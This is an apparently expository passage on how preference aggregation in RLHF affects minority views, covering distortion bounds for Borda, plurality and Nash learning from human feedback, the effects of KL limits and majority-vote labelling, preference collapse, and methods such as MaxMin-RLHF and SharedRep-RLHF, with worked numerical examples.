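Voting theorists first studied distortion in elections where every voter ranks the candidates without error. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) summarises the classical results. If each voter's utilities for m candidates add up to 1, plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, has a distortion of order m², and no other rule that always names a single winner does better.

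With m candidates, the plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the voters, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to each of them, so the winner's average utility is at least 1/m². No candidate can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most m². With ten candidates, the winner is guaranteed only a hundredth of the best possible average. Choosing partly at random reduces the distortion, but it still grows at least with the square root of m, much like Zhao and colleagues' bound for a single rater's prompts.

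The Borda rule, which ordinary reward models follow, has no finite bound in this setting. Suppose three equal groups of raters favour responses a, c and d respectively. Each rater values their favourite at 1 and everything else at practically 0, but ranks response b second, with the other two in random order below it. Response b wins 67% of its comparisons and each favourite wins 44%. The Borda rule therefore picks b, which is worth practically nothing to anyone, although each of the others has an average utility of a third.

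This example works only because raters always put b second, even though they hardly care about it. If they chose by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 5, a rater who likes only a would pick between b and c almost at random. Response b would then lose to each of the other three by 66% to 34% and come last.

### The loss that no method can avoid

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang work out how much this noise helps. In their model, each user has a personal utility between 0 and 1 for every response to a prompt. Users choose between responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own utilities and a shared β. The developer gets unlimited comparisons but doesn't know the utilities behind them.

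They prove that if each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. Unlike the classical bounds, it doesn't keep growing as the number of responses increases.

The loss comes from the curvature of the logistic function. With β = 5, a utility gap of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better response by 1.25 percentage points above 50%. At that rate, a gap of 1 would add 125 points, but it adds only 49.3 because the curve flattens as the chance approaches 100%. Dividing 125 by 49.3 gives the bound of 2.5. Per unit of utility, weak preferences can affect the vote up to 2.5 times as much as strong ones.

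The proof uses this to construct a case where comparisons don't reveal the best response. Suppose 2.5% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority's strong preference exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair of responses splits the vote evenly. Response a has an average utility of 0.025, and the others have about 0.010. But the data would look the same if any other response had taken a's place, so no method can do better than a random pick, which is nearly always wrong with a hundred responses.

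This is a loss of only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. It looks large as a ratio because both averages are close to zero. However, the same construction can produce a larger loss. If 42% of users value a at 1 and the other 58% value every other response at 0.35, all pairs still split about evenly with β = 5, but the average is 0.42 for a and 0.20 for every other response.

When a user makes two or more comparisons, a method could use information about which choices tend to go together. Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method whose probability of picking a response that loses every head-to-head majority vote is at most one divided by the number of responses. This includes RLHF.

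### Why a KL limit makes RLHF worse

The guarantees depend on the method and on whether the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. For large β, they are roughly as follows, with DPO equivalent to RLHF in this model:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
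| RLHF and DPO | Between β and order β² | At least exponential in β, or unbounded |

Without a KL limit, RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Alipour and Goyal have since lowered the upper bound for the Borda rule to twice the unavoidable loss, which for β = 5 reduces it from about 6.4 to 5.1. Their result assumes that users submit whole rankings and that all pairs count equally. They prove the same upper bound for the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. Plurality does far worse because similar responses split the first-choice votes. For β = 5, its distortion is at least about 70 if there are enough responses.

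A KL limit changes which responses the model can choose. This example, with β = 5, follows the proof by Gölz and colleagues:

| Response | Utility to 97% of users | Utility to 3% of users | Average utility | Wins against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

In a direct comparison, 71% of users would choose a over b. But suppose c appears in the data 150 times as often as either of them. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are then against c, and b does slightly better than a in those. The reward model can't fit all three pairs at once, so it fits the common ones and scores b just above a.

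This does no harm if the model is free to give c, which has the highest score. But suppose the starting model gives a and b equally often and practically never gives c. A KL limit of log 2 is enough to move all the probability from a to b or from b to a, but not enough to make c common. RLHF therefore gives b almost every time, for an average utility of 0.03, while giving a would yield 0.19, so the distortion is about 6.5. With β = 10 and suitably adjusted numbers, the distortion is about 600.

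The example needs a large mismatch between the responses that people compared and those the starting model tends to produce. A similar mismatch could arise when a developer trains on a public dataset of other models' responses. Developers who collect comparisons on their own model's responses avoid it, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how high RLHF's distortion can get in that case.

RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same Bradley-Terry model to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In the worst case, its top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than another model on the list, though they don't claim to have found an example.

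### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced an alternative to reward models called *Nash learning from human feedback*. The method trains a network to predict, given two responses, what share of people would prefer the first. Two language models then play a game in which each generates a response, and the one that more people would prefer wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in practice, developers approximate the solution by training a model against versions of itself.

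The solution is a distribution over responses such that, if you draw one response from it and one from any other distribution, people prefer the first at least half the time. Voting theorists call this distribution a *maximal lottery* when the set of responses is finite and there is no KL limit. With a KL limit, the same limit on divergence from the starting model applies to both distributions.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method attains the lowest distortion possible under their lower bound. The proof is short:

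1. Let N be the model that Nash learning produces and B the allowed model with the highest average utility. Since nothing allowed beats N, people prefer N's responses to B's at least half the time.
2. The curvature of the logistic function limits how often a response with low average utility can win. The share of people who prefer x to y exceeds one half by at most (β/4) · (average utility of x) − (σ(β) − ½) · (average utility of y).
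3. Applied to N and B, this excess can't be negative, so (β/4) · (average utility of N) is at least (σ(β) − ½) · (average utility of B). With β = 5, B's average utility is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.5, times N's.

RLHF fails at the first step because a response with a high Borda score does well against the typical response in the dataset but can still lose to the best one. Nash learning also avoids the problem with the KL limit, because it compares N directly with every model the limit allows. In the example with three responses, Nash learning would give response a almost every time, since 71% of users prefer a to b.

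Nash learning can still choose badly, even though its guarantee is optimal. In the population where 60% slightly prefer x and 40% strongly prefer y, it picks x, just as RLHF does, and gets an average utility of 0.40 instead of 0.54. For the question about the deposit, it picks negotiating, which 55% of raters favour, however many copies of the clumsy third answer the dataset contains. Whether that is better on average than going to court depends on how strongly each group of raters feels. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can.

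### When majorities go in circles

Nash learning also produces a solution when majority preferences form a cycle, which can happen even if every individual is consistent. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60% to 40%, B to C by 60% to 40%, and C to A by 70% to 30%. Nash learning chooses B half the time, A a quarter of the time, and C a quarter of the time. Any single response wins half the time against this mixture. A reward model would rank C first because C has the highest Borda score, 55%, although most people prefer B to C.

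Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when there are no such cycles. This test is lenient because the model only has to score the majority's choice higher in each pair, not predict the size of the majority.

People can rank three responses in six ways, and Liu and colleagues find that about 6% of all possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, provided that at least three raters draw their rankings at random. The result holds if all rankings are equally likely, or if they follow a formula like Plackett-Luce in which no response is more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another.

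The near-certainty of a cycle comes more from the large number of similar responses than from deep disagreement among raters. When a few raters compare thousands of responses of similar quality, some set of three responses will form a cycle by chance, perhaps far down the ranking, where it doesn't matter. If the number of responses stayed fixed and some were more attractive than others, the majorities in a large enough panel of raters would follow the order of attractiveness, and the cycles would disappear.

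Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because, without a KL penalty, it varies its response whenever no single response wins a majority against every other. Under their assumptions about random rankings, such a winner becomes rare as responses are added. With three raters, the chance of having one falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. But when a winner exists, Nash learning gives it every time, even if it beats each alternative by only 51% to 49%. The size of the minority therefore doesn't determine whether the answers vary.

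### What β is in practice

Because utilities run from 0 to 1, β determines how often a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one. Gölz and colleagues suppose that this happens 1% of the time, which gives a β of 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning. They call this "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee". Other error rates give these figures:

| Chance of picking the worst over the best | β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
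|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

The 1% is assumed rather than measured. To measure β, a developer would have to find each user's best and worst responses and watch the user choose between them. Even then, some errors could be slips, such as clicking the wrong button. If all of them were slips unrelated to the utility gap, the much worse classical bounds would apply. The model also gives everyone the same β, but in the visual task that Xing analysed, the slope of people's choices differed about sixfold from person to person.

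The guarantee in the table improves as β falls. When choices are nearly random, their frequencies differ from 50% almost in proportion to the utility gaps, so pooling them gives nearly the right average. Careless raters are not necessarily better in practice, though, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. With β = 0.1, a utility gap of 0.1 produces a vote of 50.25% to 49.75%, and it would take well over 100,000 judgements to distinguish that from an even split.

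### Typical populations

Distortion describes the worst case, and these proofs use populations carefully balanced to produce it. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also study real preferences in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response, and that the trained model chooses between two responses with the probabilities implied by its scores.

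In that setting, they prove that pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected utility as a lottery that, for every question, picks at random one of the raters who labelled it and follows that rater's choice. In the 60–40 population, the lottery gives x 57% of the time, for an average utility of 0.46. That is better than always giving x, as RLHF does without a KL limit, but worse than always giving y. If raters make no mistakes and each has the same chance of being drawn for every question, they also have no reason to misreport their preferences under the lottery.

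In theory, this lottery can lose almost all of the achievable gain over choosing by coin flip when a few people feel very strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked for this in four datasets, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and found that the lottery lost only a limited share of the highest average utility in each. People disagreed about which options were better in the trolley data and in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people. In the kidney and food data, they differed mainly in how much they cared.

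This is some evidence that typical losses are much smaller than the worst case, but it relies on utilities inferred from each person's choices. A group with a lot at stake would be hard to spot if its members were no more consistent in their choices than anyone else. For chatbot responses, the analysis also reduces each text to 15 features, which may leave out what some people care about most.

### Is average utility the right target?

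All these results assume that a utility of 0.8 means the same for one person as for another. No number of repeated choices from each person can confirm this. In the 60–40 population, the minority prefers y by 0.8 and has a β of 10. If the minority's utilities were half as large and its β were 20, each member would choose exactly as before, but x would have the higher average utility, 0.38 against 0.36. Gölz and colleagues rule this out by giving everyone the same β, so their bounds hold only if people who choose with equal consistency also care equally.

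Wojtowicz and colleagues defend adding up utilities by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. Neither the theorem nor Shirali and colleagues' argument for weighted sums specifies the weights, so someone still has to decide how much one person's utility counts against another's. Assuming that everybody's scale runs from 0 to 1 is one way to do so.

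There is also an objection about fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both have an average of 2, but many people would prefer the first. One rule that does is *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. For two people, the products are 4 and 3. (The rule shares only its name with Nash learning.)

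One comparison per person isn't enough to apply such a rule, because it can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the distribution of preferences, if utilities are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold. A developer could then aim for average utility, Nash welfare or any other combination, but would still have to put the recovered utilities on a common scale.

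Another option is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a set level. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the chatbot data, the model with the highest average utility left some people worse off than a coin flip between responses would have. A floor prevents people from falling below its level, but it lowers average utility, and the reduction grows as the floor rises. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

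## How minority views are removed while labels are made

The results on pooling and distortion assume that each group's comparisons enter the dataset in proportion to the group's size. In practice, a minority view can disappear before then, when the developer recruits raters, decides what to show them or merges several answers into one label.

### Who the raters are

A few dozen people can produce most of a preference dataset. As Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 115 raters worked on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but 28 of them supplied most of its comparisons. A view that 5% of the population holds would be absent from about a quarter of randomly chosen groups of 28. Developers also hire raters who are available on a labelling platform and can follow its instructions, rather than choosing them at random.

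Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and rated responses from 21 language models. But they all spoke English and came from one recruitment platform, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues had similar trouble with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They aimed to match each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population. Even after a second round of recruitment for under-represented groups, 74% of the raters in India were aged 18 to 34 and only 4% were 55 or older. Raters over 55 had needed video calls for help with the software. Raters also had to know some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because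 the instructions were in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found a subset of 2,215 people roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it by education.

The choice of raters affects which model looks best. Kirk and colleagues drew panels from their US participants, found the model each panel rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited other people. Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited the population poorly. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better for the whole population than representative panels of 100, but left non-white people worse off.

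### Minority groups and minority opinions

A minority opinion is a view that relatively few people hold, and those people can belong to any group, not only a demographic minority (a group with relatively few members). Suppose a religious community makes up 10% of the population, and 60% of its members want a chatbot to mention faith when they are grieving, compared with 20% of everyone else. Overall, 24% of people want this, and three quarters of them are outside the community. Recruiting raters from the community in proportion to its size gives it a fair share of the raters, but people with this view are still outnumbered.

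Zhang, Milli and colleagues measured how opinions vary within and between countries by surveying 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 from each of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 prompts and chose one of four responses to each. Most sets of responses contrasted traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, with secular ones, or economic and physical security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country but differed little between countries, so a rater's country was a poor predictor of which responses they preferred.

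The prompts covered everyday matters such as travel and writing, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues think may explain the similarity. Kirk and colleagues encouraged participants to raise controversial topics and did find regional differences. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot. No model was the favorite of most people. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time, although each participant saw at most four models at once.

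### What the screen leaves out

Raters can choose only from the responses they are shown, which developers usually generate by sampling repeatedly from one or more models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and only 30% contained one that emphasised security. If all four responses are secular, a grieving user who wants one that draws on faith can't express this, and the label records only which secular response the user preferred.

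Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. To see whether this affects training, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to PRISM's prompts according to a chosen value. They then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favour traditional values. With ordinary sampling from one model, the trained version expressed those values more than the original in 49% of comparisons, no better than chance. With the more varied responses, it did so in 81%. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment tests the effect of the available responses, not how accurately human raters express their values.

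A forced choice also hides that a rater might accept more than one response. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A rater might accept both answers, but a comparison would record one of them as rejected.

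They asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work. This produced 321 sets of judgements, which they call preference events:

| Responses accepted | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1.9% |
| One | 90 | 28.0% |
| Two | 140 | 43.6% |
| All three | 85 | 26.5% |

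In *Hidden Consensus*, participants accepted more than one response in 70.1% of events and gave 625 acceptances in total. If they had been allowed to choose only one response each time, at least 310 of those acceptances, about half, would have been lost. Participants who accepted two responses may still have clearly preferred one, but the study didn't measure this.

Choosing one winner per prompt also discards responses that most raters accept. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three raters accepted two or more responses. The third response on the list won for only 14 prompts, although a majority accepted it for 73. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so win counts depend partly on how Chua and colleagues broke ties.

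The 79% is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each had accepted every response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The figure therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and doesn't by itself show that they held distinct cultural views. Their written reasons are better evidence, though the paper gives only a few examples. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical response, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

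The study was also small. Chua and colleagues selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, and 20 remained in the final sample, with only one person in some older age bands. They chose prompts likely to divide people and don't claim to estimate how often this happens in Malaysia as a whole. They suggest that 79% is a lower bound for their prompts, because some raters may not have known the regional or ethnic issues involved. That isn't certain, since such raters could also accept responses that better-informed people would reject.

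### From several answers to one label

HH-RLHF and PRISM have one rater per prompt, so a minority view keeps its share of the labels, but nobody can tell which pairs people would disagree on. When several raters judge the same pair, the standard practice is to keep only the majority's choice (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, 2025).

Suppose 30% of raters hold a view that makes them prefer response x, everyone else prefers y, and the developer assigns raters to pairs at random. With three raters, the minority view wins if all three hold it, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. It also wins if exactly two hold it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7, or 18.9%. In total, the view decides 21.6% of the labels. Other cases work out as follows:

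| Raters who hold the view | One rater per pair | Three | Five | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Taking a majority vote among more raters makes the majority's preference look stronger. If 30% of raters hold the minority view, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the majority-vote labels scores the majority's preferred response higher by 0.85 with one rater per pair, 1.29 with three and 1.64 with five. Storing all five answers instead would keep the minority's share at 30% and the gap at 0.85.

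Random assignment of raters also affects how often a minority view wins. If the same five people judged every pair, a view held by two of them would lose every vote, despite having 40% support.

Some developers also discard pairs on which raters disagree. The public version of HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer, leaves out pairs with high disagreement. If a developer kept only the pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed, a view held by 30% of raters would decide 5.5% of the remaining labels, and 44% of the pairs would be lost. Developers do have a practical reason to filter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting.

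### What divided raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). They call a pair *diverging* if raters preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

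Mistakes alone could produce disagreement rates like these. If four raters all preferred the same response but each clicked the wrong one 10% of the time, they would disagree on 34% of pairs. But occasional mistakes are less likely to explain the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs in which each response had at least one rater who considered it significantly better.

To find the causes, Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories. A pair could belong to several:

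| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
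| Factual errors and faulty output | 14% | 24% |

In one case, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server, while the other imitated its command prompt. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so raters could disagree without either group being wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve style or unclear prompts. They inferred these causes from the responses without asking the raters, and the three of them who categorised the same pairs agreed only moderately. There is still fairly strong evidence that many disagreements are not just due to careless rating.

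Standard reward models don't detect these divisions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, averaged over raters, and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 when raters agreed on the better response and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. It was 1.22 for diverging pairs and 1.34 for those with strong preferences on both sides. The model therefore scored strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

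For every reward model tested that gives each response a single score, a small gap between two responses' scores was slightly worse than a coin flip at identifying pairs that strongly divided raters. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help.

Their alternative, like the distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a mean and a spread for each response. Unlike that method, it uses ties and the strength of each preference, and it accounts for raters judging similar responses similarly. Given one pair that strongly divided raters and one other pair, it identified the divided one 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while predicting preferences as accurately as a standard model. The earlier method identified it 55% and 57% of the time and predicted preferences much less accurately. A developer who relied on the new method would still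 miss many divisions.

Using an AI judge instead of human raters also removes minority views. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. When people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### When dissent is an error

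Majority voting works well when raters are answering the same question, it has a correct answer, and each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of noticing that a response gives the wrong legal deadline. If they judge independently, the majority is right 90% of the time with three raters and 94% with five. The calculation is the same as for a minority view, but here the outvoted answers are mistakes. But if each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing the error, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and voting usually removes the correct answers.

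A developer can identify some careless raters with questions that have an obvious answer. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues included requests with only one relevant response, and removed raters who failed these tests at least twice. If the user had asked for a school science essay, for example, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise. Rewarding agreement between raters, as Whitfill and Slocum did, is riskier because it gives people with unusual preferences a reason to guess what the others will say.

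*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes asking raters the same question again later, rewording it, and changing the order of the responses. A rater whose answer depends on the order probably doesn't have a settled preference. But raters who consistently disagree don't always have different preferences. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They are judging different qualities, so the developer needs to make the question clearer. A rater who is sure of the wrong legal deadline will also answer consistently.

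Raters explained their choice in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons. These written reasons can help a developer tell whether someone rejected a response because of a false belief or because it was too long. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes a similar distinction when preparing data. It filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of judgement, which its reward model represents as a range of possible scores.

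*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports tests in which removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed answers may not have reflected real preferences, but they could also have come from a group whose members shared a view and answered less consistently. A developer could check by comparing the removed raters' backgrounds and stated reasons with those of the other raters, if the dataset still contains their individual answers.

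## How training amplifies the majority, and methods that protect smaller groups

Even when a minority's comparisons all reach the dataset, training can make its preferred responses rare. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response x, 40% prefer y, and the reward model fits this split exactly. The fitted score gap is log(0.6/0.4), which is log 1.5, or about 0.41. After training, the model's odds of giving x instead of y are

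(starting odds) × 1.5^(1/λ).

If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives x this often:

| KL coefficient λ | 60% of raters prefer x | 51% of raters prefer x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only when λ = 1. Developers choose λ to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, not to represent minorities fairly, so how often the model gives y is a side effect.

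### Preference collapse

The starting model matters as much as λ. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term *preference collapse* for a trained model virtually disregarding a minority preference, and they trace it to a lopsided starting model. With λ = 1, a model that starts by giving x 99% of the time ends at 99.3%. One that starts at 1% ends at 1.5%, even though most people prefer x, so the majority's preference can collapse too. Lowering λ to 0.1 weakens the starting model's influence, and the same 1% becomes 37%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) applies the term "preference collapse" to training without a KL penalty, where the model always gives the highest-scoring response.

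Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses and compared their probabilities under the starting versions of two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response was often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. If each extra token has a probability of 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. But a model can express the same view in many ways, so comparing exact wordings doesn't show that whole viewpoints disappear. Xiao and colleagues also cite more direct evidence from a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

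Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety, so that training maximises the average of r(x) − log π(x). At the optimum, π(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)), so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the model, whatever the starting model. Using this objective directly made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text, because there are far more meaningless responses than meaningful ones and the reward model doesn't reliably give the meaningless ones low scores. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability, and keep the KL term for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

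When a model doesn't know who is asking, matching the split in preferences gives fewer users the response they prefer than always choosing the majority's response. If 60% of users prefer x and 40% prefer y, a model that always gives x satisfies 60% of them. A model that gives x 60% of the time and y 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Matching is also a poor goal for questions of fact. If 40% of raters prefer an answer with a wrong legal deadline because they miss the error, the model would give the wrong deadline 40% of the time.

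### Raising the lowest group's reward

Another option is to decide which group's loss matters most. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a theorem about how far a pooled reward model departs from each group's preferences. The pooled model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their size. Suppose 90% of a majority but only 10% of a minority prefer x, and the minority makes up 20% of raters. The pooled share is 74%, 16 points from the majority's figure and 64 from the minority's.

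From this distance they derive a lower bound on how much worse off a group is with the pooled model than with a model trained for that group alone. The bound is above zero for any group whose preferences are distinctive enough, and it rises as the group gets smaller. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. However, no single model can fully satisfy two groups that want opposite responses, however a developer trains it, so their own method can't remove the loss either. It changes who bears the loss, by maximising the reward of the group that does worst:

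the lowest value of E[r_g(x)] over all groups g, minus λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The method works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups and create a reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes that rater's comparisons most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to its raters' comparisons, and repeat step 2 until the assignments settle.
4. Train the language model in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the model to raise it.

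The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 played the raters. A single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell quickly as the groups became less equal:

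| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three pairs of groups. MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 54.5% to 60.0% of comparisons for all six groups, while pooled training with a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority won only 45% to 46% for the minority groups. But MaxMin-RLHF apparently learned from groups of equal size, so pooled training at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beat that version by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, measured on only 50 prompts.

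Step 4 also has the problem that Shirali and colleagues raise, that people's choices don't determine who is worst off. A developer could set each group's average reward to zero for the starting model's responses. The worst-off group would then be the one that has gained least from training, which isn't necessarily the group the model serves worst.

### Small groups with little data

A separate reward model for a small group has few comparisons to learn from. If a group supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, or 100, its model's estimation error is roughly ten times that of a model fitted to all 10,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the two groups did about equally well only once the minority share reached about 20%.

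Mukherjee and colleagues use all the comparisons to learn a small number of traits that matter to several groups, such as brevity or correctness. Each group's comparisons then determine only how much weight that group puts on each trait. Training raises the lowest group's reward, as in MaxMin-RLHF. They derive an error bound for each group that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset. The bound seems too optimistic, because a group that supplied no comparisons would have unknown weights, however much data the others supplied. Still, a few weights take less data to estimate than a whole reward model.

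They tested the method on film reviews and on school maths problems. In the first task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. In the second, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief ones and the minority preferred detailed reasoning. The table gives the minority's average score:

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
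|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. SharedRep-RLHF helped most when the minority was very small, and in maths it did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at minority shares of 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF's maths score was much lower at a 5% share than at 1%, although the minority had five times as much data, so the results probably vary considerably between training runs. Both tasks were designed so that the groups shared a trait, which favours SharedRep-RLHF. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the developer knows each rater's group.

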